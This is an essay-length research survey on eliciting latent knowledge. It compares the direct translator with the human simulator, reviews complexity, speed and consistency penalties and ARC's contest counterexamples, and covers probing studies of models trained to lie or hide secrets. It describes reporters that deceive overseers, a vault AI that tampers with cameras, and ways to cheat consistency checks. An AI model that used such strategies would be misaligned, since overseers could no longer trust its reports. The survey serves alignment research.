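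Larger objects slow the translator down too, because it has to check every cell in a pattern. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger, so that the simulator's work grows more slowly. The simulator can get its counts of live cells without reading every cell, because the predictor has to calculate those counts for its own forecast. A more serious gap is that the analysis considers how long it takes to check one explanation of the counts, but not how many explanations the simulator has to check. If there are a great many, the translator could still be faster.

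The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 that attracted 197 proposals, many of which relied on other kinds of penalty. In its counterexamples to several of these proposals, the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. The center later returned to the Game of Life, using gliders as a simple test when it began to look for the reasons behind correlations in a model's outputs.

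### Can the translator be more complex than the predictor?

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however complex the correct translation was. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that this requirement would make the problem unsolvable, because no practical training process could find an arbitrarily complex translator. Demski suggested looking for a reason the correct translation can't be too complex.

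Christiano replied that the translator could be arbitrarily complex, but he didn't think it could be so relative to the predictor. For example, it might always need 0.1% as much computation as the predictor. The computation it needed would then grow without limit as predictors got larger, but training both together would take hardly more computation than training the predictor alone. Demski had already assumed that complexity was measured relative to the predictor, so they disagreed less than it first seemed.

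Christiano based this on his account of knowledge. If the predictor knows only the facts its computation uses to make better forecasts, then a translator shouldn't need to be much more complex than that part of the computation, apart from a fixed amount for the human's model. He called this a hope and didn't offer a proof.

Christiano's claim was about computation, and in the Game of Life a predictor that tracks whole histories of the grid does far more computation than a translator that checks them for a pattern. The translator may still have a longer description, because the game's laws fit into a few lines while the translator may have to store patterns of a million cells. Christiano and colleagues accepted that a translator could be longer than a predictor that applies a few simple rules over and over. However, a predictor also has to describe likely starting states, which in a realistic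 case include everything it knows about people. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would solve the problem, but they didn't consider the question settled.

Even if Christiano is right about computation, a speed penalty may still favor the simulator. Suppose a predictor uses 10¹⁶ operations and its translator uses 0.1% of that, or 10¹³. A simulator that answers easy questions in 10⁸ operations is still 100,000 times faster. Christiano's limit would keep the translator practical to run, but it wouldn't ensure that training produces the translator rather than the simulator.

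Demski tried to make the limit precise by defining "L-knowledge". The predictor has L-knowledge of a fact in a given situation if some program can determine the fact from a complete record of the predictor's computation and meets two conditions. The program may give no answer in some situations, but every answer it gives must be right. Its score on Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, must be less than L.

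The definition is meant to exclude information that we could extract only with enormous effort. In Demski's example, a programmer who owns a book about a fast sorting method counts as knowing how to write it, because the programmer can look it up, but someone with only an encrypted copy does not. However, a program could meet the definition trivially by recognising one situation, giving the stored answer for it and declining to answer in all others. Demski noticed this problem, and also conceded that some facts we would want to count as known might not qualify. Even if a suitable program exists, training might take far too long to find it.

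A later commentator objected that Christiano's limit applies only to facts the predictor represents explicitly. For example, the predictor might represent where the diamond and the vault's walls are, but not whether the diamond is inside the vault. The translator would have to work that out, which is easy, but other calculations could be arbitrarily hard. The commentator also pointed out that once a screen covers the camera, events behind it no longer affect the video, so the predictor might not know about them in Christiano's sense. This is a limitation, but overseers who learn about the screen already have a good reason to reject the plan.

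Leo Gao, another AI safety researcher, argued that no method can reliably find the direct translator unless it takes the particular predictor into account. Two predictors might forecast the same video even though only one represents the fact that a thief will take the diamond. A reporter that is a direct translator for one might act as a human simulator for the other. A reader replied that a translator used with the wrong predictor would more likely produce gibberish. That seems right for most pairs of predictors, and the training data would then rule out the mismatched translator. But the data would not rule out a simulator that reads only the video. The length penalty on that simulator is the same for every predictor that represents the video in the same way, so it doesn't rise when the direct translator gets longer.

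Gao thought the problem might still be solvable in practice if AI models used concepts close enough to ours to keep the translator simple. This is more plausible for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote using human concepts. But Gao had become less optimistic, because a predictor with unlimited computing power would do best to simulate something like individual air molecules, so human concepts must stop being the best ones at some point. Models' concepts might become more human-like as the models grow and then less so, perhaps before the models are powerful enough to be dangerous. Gao therefore warned against reading too much into experiments that find increasingly human-like concepts in larger models.

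## Penalties on how the translator uses the model

A human simulator reads only the forecast video, so its length and speed hardly depend on the rest of the predictor, whereas the direct translator's do. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried penalising how a reporter uses the predictor, starting with which parts of the computation the reporter reads.

### Charging for late parts of the computation

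The predictor produces its forecast video at the end of its computation. A human simulator needs that video, but a direct translator can read the variables for the diamond itself, which the predictor calculates earlier. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalizing a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, as well as for its own computation. Without the second penalty, a reporter could read the predictor's raw inputs and recompute everything else with no penalty.

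Suppose a thief takes the diamond in the fifth minute of an hour-long video and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips in the fiftieth minute. If the predictor works through events in order, using one unit of computation per minute of video, the translator can report the theft after five units. The simulator needs all sixty, because it has to know whether a viewer will ever see a clue.

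However, a reporter can sometimes determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. For example, a thief might first tamper with the camera so that it shows a safe diamond whatever happens, then steal the diamond only if nobody could notice. After the tampering, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it is still uncertain whether the thief will steal it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or people will believe that it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter will then call the diamond safe even when it has been stolen and the camera hides the theft, which is the case we care about.

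Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed letting the reporter read only a small, fixed set of variables for each question. The Center replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, in whatever order it worked them out. A reporter that can read only fixed positions in the list might be unable to answer most questions. If the reporter may choose where to look as it goes along, the penalty fails again in the case where the thief fixes the camera first.

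### Suspicious correlations

A human simulator treats each video separately, so its answers may look odd when we compare many of them. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some range of action sequences, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

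Some of these sequences have an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly accessing the same memory location. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera's data, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% when X is present. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1%. As a result, when X is present, the predictor gives about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while people give only a 2% chance.

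When the simulated person sees the diamond, the two possible explanations are tampering and a successful defence. Both were equally unlikely beforehand, so each gets a probability of about one half. Half of the videos with X show the diamond, so each explanation gets an average probability of 25% across all the videos with X.

| When X is present | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if independent |
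|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

(On these assumptions the simulator's figure for both should be nearer 0.25%, which makes the mismatch slightly worse.) In the simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. We could penalise a reporter for this negative correlation. The two might also be incompatible in a real vault, which would give the translator a negative correlation too, but the simulator's would still be stronger. For features that make the diamond look safe less often than people expect, the simulator's correlation is positive, so we would penalise a positive correlation instead.

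A reporter can cheat by starting with the human simulator's answers, looking for correlations of this kind, and adjusting the answers to push the correlations the other way. It would then look even more consistent than the translator. This seems to take a lot of computation, because it requires knowing in which direction people are wrong about each feature, and the obvious way to find out is to run the whole predictor on many inputs. But a model only slightly better than the human's might reveal the same mistakes. If the human's model has size N, the better model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, a million runs of the better model take about 0.0002% as much computation as one run of the predictor.

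Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They didn't consider this argument conclusive, and thought some other check might still give the translator a large speed advantage.

### Counting shared information once

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. That test would be meaningless for a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggested adding a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with.

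The logarithm turns this into a penalty on the length of the predictor and reporter together. If a reporter R works with 2ᵏ predictors, someone who already has R needs only about k more bits to specify which of them is the actual predictor, P. The reporter's length plus the new penalty is therefore roughly

K(R) + K(P | R),

which is the length of a joint description of R and P. Information that they share counts only once.

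Suppose P takes 10,000 bits. The translator takes 6,000, but 5,500 of these also contain information about P, much as a dictionary contains information about the language it translates. The simulator takes 1,000 bits and contains no information about P.

| Reporter | Reporter's length | Bits still needed for P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 6,000 | 4,500 | 10,500 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

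The joint penalty selects the translator, although it is six times as long as the simulator.

A simulator can escape the penalty on working with many predictors by storing a copy of P and talking nonsense whenever it finds itself attached to a different predictor. A random spot check before each answer is enough, so this takes little extra time. In the example, escaping gains nothing, because the copy adds 10,000 bits. But a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description. A model of physics may track a vast number of atoms using the same few laws for all of them. If P takes only 300 bits, the simulator and its copy take 1,300, and the translator's 6,000 are far too many. Knowing the translator can save us at most the 300 bits of P. The joint penalty can therefore select the translator only if

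K(translator) − K(simulator) < K(P).

P gets longer if it also has to describe people, but Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the simulator describes how people answer questions just as fully as the translator does. Both reporters therefore save the same number of bits on the human part of P, and the rest of P would still have to make up the difference between them.

Nobody can count the predictors that a reporter works with. The sample code in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* instead trains a second predictor to be as simple as possible while still giving plausible answers through the same reporter. The penalty is then

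complexity(R) + complexity(P) − complexity(second predictor).

A simulator allows the second predictor to be much simpler than P, so the simulator's penalty includes most of P's complexity. The penalty is smaller for a translator that depends on the details of P.

This version has its own problems. The simplest predictor that gives plausible answers may be one that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen. To exclude it, we would also have to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to stay in place given where it was a moment ago. A reporter could also improve its score by making the second predictor hard to find. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with Christiano on an earlier proposal of this type, describes many problems with that proposal and ways to patch some of them.

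### Replacing a definition with a search

If the predictor is simple, we can try to shorten the translator as well. Suppose the predictor describes everything in terms of quarks. An explicit definition of which configurations of quarks are diamonds would be very long. Christiano and colleagues suggest saying only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. The translator's description then consists of these facts, a family of functions to search, and an instruction to find one that fits them. Training adjusts this short description so that the translator answers well once the search has found a function.

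The translator needs only enough facts to distinguish diamonds from everything else. The simulator needs everything people believe about diamonds, because any of those beliefs might affect an answer. The beliefs the translator leaves out can serve as a test. If the configurations the search finds also scratch glass, for example, it has probably found the right ones.

The Game of Life figures from the length comparison show how many bits this could save. In that comparison, the translator stored each object as a pattern of n cells, at one bit per cell, and the simulator stored rules of 400 + 10 log₂ n bits. To single out one of the 2ⁿ patterns, the facts have to exclude nearly all the others, but a short statement can do that. For example, very few patterns move one cell diagonally every four steps. Suppose three such facts take 50 bits each, the search procedure takes 100 bits, and the pattern's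 size takes log₂ n bits.

| Cells in the pattern | Translator that stores the pattern (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Translator that searches (bits) | Patterns to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 466 | 257 | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| 489 | 489 | 489 | 259 | 2⁴⁸⁹ |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 533 | 263 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 599 | 270 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

With these figures, the searching translator is shorter than the simulator at every size. Three facts may be too few, but even if the search needed all the simulator's rules, the gap for a million cells would shrink from 999,401 bits to about 100.

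The searching translator is shorter but takes far longer to run, because trying every pattern of 489 cells takes about 10¹⁴⁷ attempts. Levin's measure also counts running time, so these attempts add at least 489 bits to the translator's score. The total is at least 748 bits, which is worse than storing the pattern.

The reporter could do the search once, before it sees any questions, and reuse the result. Christiano and colleagues also had in mind gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which improves a solution in small steps instead of trying every possibility. But it works only if partly correct solutions score better than wrong ones. A glider with one cell out of place may not glide, so checking only whether a pattern glides may not show that it is close to correct.

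Even a fast search may return the human simulator. The search tests candidate functions against human beliefs about diamonds, and the simulator reproduces those beliefs by design. For example, the function "a person who watched the video would say that this is a diamond" picks out things that are rare and that the simulated person believes are hard, sparkly and from the mantle. If the family of functions includes the simulator, the search may therefore find it before it finds the translator.

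The Game of Life example avoids this problem because its search considers only patterns of cells, and the simulator isn't one. With a real predictor, we would have to exclude the simulator without knowing how the predictor represents the world. Christiano and colleagues hoped to learn a suitable family through training instead of designing it by hand, but they weren't sure that one exists. This is a serious gap, because a rule that reliably excluded human simulators would already achieve most of what the other penalties were meant to achieve.

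### Two proposals from the prize contest

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those it thought overcame every counterexample it had listed. It then looked for new counterexamples to the winners.

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world don't cause large changes in its answers. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond. He takes one second to put it up on the first attempt and halves the time on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports that the diamond is missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth.

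To use this, we need to define a small change in the world. The obvious measure, how much the predictor's internal state has changed, may mislead. If the predictor stores sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but may greatly change the world it describes. The translator's answers then change abruptly, and a human simulator's answers may be more continuous. Requiring a smoother internal state may not help, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can make a large difference to where it is a few seconds later.

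Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant called "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. One model produces a summary that is good enough to answer a large set of questions, and training penalises the summary if another model can reconstruct the video from it. A human simulator needs the video, so it should be unable to answer questions from the summary.

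The Alignment Research Center replied that the compressor could simulate what a person would believe on seeing the video and pass on only that person's answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers fit into 20 bits whether they are true or a deceived person's, so making the summary small doesn't favour the truth. The person's answers may even compress better, since they leave out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

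This counterexample is weaker than the one against continuity. The simplest way to find the ideal summary is to list every world the person considers possible, which would take far too long. The Alignment Research Center conceded that the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder, and expected the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

### Asking why a reporter is consistent

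In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about judging a reporter by why its answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both the translator and the simulator will usually give answers that fit this expectation. The translator's answers fit because something in the predictor connects the diamond's position at one time to its position at the next. In a very simple predictor, this might be a strong connection between two artificial neurons. The simulator's answers fit largely because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

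They considered rewarding reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, or an explanation that depends on the predictor and not on the reporter. They also considered asking how much better a given explanation fits if the reporter is matching the human's and the predictor's pictures of the same world. If the reporter searches for consistent stories, its consistency is little evidence of a correct match. They admitted they couldn't say exactly what counts as an explanation.

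The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) develops the idea in a way that may not need a translator. We start with cases in which we trust that the diamond stayed in the vault, and look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, we ask whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the explanation fails even if the replica is perfect to the atom, since the arrangement looks unchanged only because the robber copied it.

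This replaces the problem of choosing a map with the problems of defining an explanation, using it to judge a single case, and finding one for a real model. Researchers can test cruder versions of this approach without solving these problems. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. The detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

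By 2026 the Alignment Research Center had mostly set anomaly detection aside. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as an optional part of the plan and reports that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The main plan is now to understand a model well enough to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, and then train it to lower that estimate. The center wants to make this estimate by analysing the model's internal workings, without assuming that the model behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs.

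This plan uses description length in a new way, to express the structure that training puts into a model. For example, AlphaZero is a neural network that plays board games. A short program containing the rules of those games, a learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce the network, but only by repeating its training. Longer programs could reproduce it faster, and the Alignment Research Center suggests that a series of programs of increasing length might capture what there is to understand about it. The center also wants to record structure as training adds it, because someone could in principle scramble a finished network so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do.

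So far the estimates work best on networks with random weights, and trained networks are much harder. According to AIcrowd, which ran a contest with the center in 2026 to improve the estimates, the center's methods beat running the network on sample inputs when the network is wide, but they break down as networks get deeper.

Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He still believes explanations could help to define training objectives in terms of the causes of what we observe, such as a diamond that is really there. But the center has spent little time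 on this recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

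## What restricting the map does in neural networks

Explanations are hard to find in neural networks partly because a network allows as many absurd maps as a rock does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how many of these maps different restrictions rule out. Networks suit such tests because an experimenter can read and overwrite every internal value.

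### Swapping parts of a network's state

Their work uses causal abstraction, a standard for when a network implements an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that, if an experimenter changes the part of the network matched to a variable, the output changes as it would if that variable had changed in the algorithm. Chalmers's conditionals impose much the same requirement on a physical system.

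One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". A possible algorithm checks which of the two people is giving. If it is the second person, the answer is the first name, and otherwise it is the second name. We can test whether a network works this way with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on the sentence above, where the answer is "Juana".
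2. Run it on "Anna and Ben found a coin. Anna gave it to", where the answer is "Ben".
3. Take the part of the state that supposedly records who is giving, and copy it from the coin run into the mango run.
4. Check whether the network now completes the mango sentence with "Kristi", as the algorithm would.

The share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

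The copied part can also be a set of variables computed from the neurons' activations, the numbers they produce. An alignment map is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into an equal number of these variables. The experimenter swaps some of the variables and converts the result back into activations. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the experimenter can only choose which neurons to swap. A linear map rotates or reflects the space of activations. A non-linear map is a small neural network.

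### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. They made five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
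- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

They also proved that the second assumption, though it sounds strict, almost surely holds for transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) with random weights and exact arithmetic.

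Each layer still contains the whole input, so the map can recover it, compute the algorithm's variables itself and store them in the new variables. A swap then usually creates a combination of values that no real input produces. The map can convert each such combination into any state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. As with Putnam's rock, the map supplies the structure, though here it must also give the right results under swaps.

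The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, since constructing it requires perfect knowledge of the network and it may not be learnable from examples.

### Reading an algorithm into random weights

In practice, training could often find such a map. The experiments used four Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and trained each map on a million interventions. For models with random weights, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on the sentence task at every model size. These models could not complete the sentences, so they did not even satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

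The largest of the four models starts to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfectly accurate before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability but was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

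A second task shows how the restriction can determine what a researcher concludes. A small network receives two pairs of vectors and has to determine whether both pairs match or neither does. With non-linear maps, the two separate comparisons can be found with almost perfect accuracy in every layer. With linear maps, they are easy to find in the early layers but much harder to find in the third, so a researcher who used only linear maps might naturally conclude that the network has combined them by then.

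Sutter and colleagues also tested the maps for the sentence task on names that had not appeared in the maps' training data.

| Map (410-million-parameter model) | Random weights, familiar names | Random weights, new names | Trained model, familiar names | Trained model, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Low | Low | Nearly perfect | Fairly high |
| Non-linear | 100% | Fails | Nearly perfect | Perfect |

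Testing on new names ruled out the absurd map without a complexity penalty, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. But such tests do not always work. In the task with four vectors, the test vectors were also new, and non-linear maps still reached over 80% on networks with random weights. Presumably a map that has learned to compare two vectors can also compare new ones. Testing on new cases therefore catches maps that work like lookup tables more reliably than maps that do the computation themselves, as the clock-reading map does.

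Requiring a map to be linear limits the computation it can do, much like the earlier rule that a map may apply a cut-off to each wire but may not combine wires. It does not necessarily make the map short, since a rotation of a layer with 1,000 neurons takes 499,500 separate numbers to specify. Whether this is the right limit depends on how networks store information. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers had found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour linear maps because the maps' accuracy followed the models' ability, but admitted that they could not turn this intuition into a formal argument. They saw no principled way to decide how much complexity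 to accept for more accuracy.

### Counting the explanations that fit

Even tightly restricted maps can allow a great many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed every part of the network that computes XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. There were about 536 per circuit, or some 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different formulas for XOR and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect accuracy. They found 159 such places,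 including some for each formula. They counted readings that differed only by swapping 0 and 1 as one, so the exact ties between AND and OR do not explain these totals.

Méloux and colleagues reported that neither simplicity nor sparsity (how much of the network a circuit leaves out) could single out one explanation. They also doubted that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Limiting the size of circuits shortens the list of explanations but still leaves far too many. When they varied the width of the network, they counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of its components, because a full count would have taken too long. The median number of explanations still rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one.

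Training one network to compute several logic gates at once helped somewhat. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not clearly fall further with more gates.

These totals exaggerate the practical problem, because they count the same formula twice if it fits two different sets of neurons. Someone who wants to know only which formula the network uses can ignore that difference. The explanations also agree on all four of XOR's possible inputs, whereas a direct translator and a human simulator disagree in cases that people cannot check.

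### Truth, or what the model will say

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if all of it is correct, because an agent that simulates its evaluator can perform just as well in training as an honest one. The proof covers training methods that are indifferent between equally capable agents. A restriction on how a reporter reads a model's internal states is not indifferent in this way, so it might still help, and researchers can test whether it does.

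The usual restricted reporter is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in a layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, when checking addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. They trained each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

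They fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In Alice's prompts the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to track either. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of their seven methods averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

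These results come from the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, usually around the middle of the network. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output rather than the truth. Since a probe on a late layer is exactly as simple as one on a middle layer, picking out the truth depended on the choice of layer as well as on simplicity.

Two of the methods looked for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. They rarely followed the model's output, which gives some support to judging reporters by consistency. But they recovered only 54% of the gap, and they did worse when Mallen and colleagues fitted them on all the questions, including Bob's.

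The wrong answers in these experiments are much cruder than a human simulator's. In one set of questions, the Bob version calls a sentence a contradiction whenever it contains a word like "not" or "never". The experiments therefore show that a probe can avoid copying mistakes a model was trained to make, but they give little evidence about whether it would avoid a detailed model of what people believe.

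*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) made the ambiguity in the training data explicit with a simple game. A model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted only on those trials has no data that distinguishes them. For a model that always lied to rivals, such a probe scored 0.006 at the final layer on rival trials, ranking the cases almost perfectly backwards, as a probe that followed the prescribed answer would. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

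Both are linear probes on the same layer, so a complexity penalty would give no reason to prefer the correct one. In another model, two probes were both perfect on ally trials, but one scored 0.080 on the rival trials and the other 0.986. The better probe had been trained on labelled data from the rival trials, though it also had about twice as many examples, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. In eliciting latent knowledge, overseers lack such labels. At earlier layers, however, probes fitted on ally trials alone also reached 1.000 on the rival trials, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding about middle layers. The secret bit appeared in the prompt, so the probes may have read a stored copy of it rather than something the model had worked out.

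Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came closer to comparing truth with human belief. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested probes on false statements that people of the time accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. They scaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training a 70-billion-parameter model to stay in character raised the score of the period beliefs by only 0.05, although the model played its parts convincingly. A deeper form of character training raised it by 0.12, and the resulting model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged.

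So the probe scores mostly did not shift to match the character's beliefs. But period beliefs still scored 0.43 after the lighter training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before any training. The probe therefore gives a statement that many people once believed a considerably higher score than an ordinary falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. If so, the scores could partly reflect what people tend to say.

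### Explainers that answer in English

Other researchers give up simple maps and train a language model to interpret activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training used about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and tasks that involved predicting the surrounding text.

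They tested the oracles on models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). These models use a secret but deny knowing it. One kind gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tests. Yet the most effective technique Cywiński and colleagues had found used no map and involved only writing the beginning of a revealing reply and letting the model finish it.

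An explainer this powerful can succeed without translating the model's internal states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that text alone, much as a human simulator would. Reconstruction cannot explain the results on secret words, because the prompts do not contain those words, but it can inflate scores on easier tests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports good results on a common test without any access to the model's internals. It also finds that an explainer's descriptions may reflect its own knowledge more than that of the model it describes.

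Natural language autoencoders are trained without human answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' original design. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the descriptions preserve about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

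A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with 40 conversations. The correct description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims made false only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The training objective therefore selects descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, and many false descriptions do that nearly as well as the true one.

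More training does not reliably fix this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Changing the objective so that a description has to fit the whole range of activations compatible with it made these details increase more slowly, without losing the gains in usefulness. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge or catch a model that had made something up. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

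### Models that share our concepts

All the language models in these experiments learned from human-written text. Such models are the most likely to have a short map to human concepts, so the success of linear probes on them is weak evidence about a predictor that represents the world in an unfamiliar way. The experimenters also needed to know the right answers to score the probes, so Mallen and colleagues chose questions that people can answer and used the harder ones as a substitute for questions that nobody can answer.

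The explainers depend even more on shared concepts. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model it examines, and an autoencoder has to describe everything in English. If a model used a concept with no short English description, the autoencoder might leave it out or use the nearest familiar word. The descriptions lose 20% to 40% of the variation. That lost portion could include such concepts or could be unimportant detail, and the reconstruction measure does not distinguish the two.

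A model trained only on the moves of the board game Othello gives a small example of mismatched concepts. Researchers first looked for the colour of the piece on each square, and needed a non-linear map to find it. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear map was enough to tell whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. Converting that answer to colour means combining it with whose turn it is, which is an XOR, and no linear map can compute XOR. The restriction to linear maps had excluded the right translation because people had asked about the wrong concept.

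Researchers could repair this case because the board is simple and they knew where every piece was. If a predictor's concepts differ from ours in thousands of ways, the direct translator might need many such steps, and a linear restriction would then exclude it. The same restriction might not exclude a human simulator. Representing what people believe would help a model predict what they write, and a linear probe might be able to read that representation.

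## How the implementation problem and the translation problem differ

Researchers could check their map of the Othello model's internal states against the board. Overseers of the SmartVault can check a reporter only on easy questions, but the hard questions also have true answers, because the diamond is either in the vault or not. Philosophers who ask whether a warming rock is a NOT gate have no such fact to check. They can examine the rock, the gate's definition and the proposed map, but they still have to decide whether the map is good enough.

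| | Implementation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| What the map starts from | Physical states of a rock, chip or brain | Internal states of a predictor |
| What it produces | States of a formal machine | Answers to questions about the world |
| What it has to fit | The machine's rules, including those for states that never occur | People's answers in cases they understand |
| Its main rival | A gerrymandered map | A human simulator |

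In the implementation problem, a map from a chip to a machine has to be consistent with all of the machine's rules, whereas in the translation problem a reporter only has to match people's answers, so it can use almost nothing inside the predictor.

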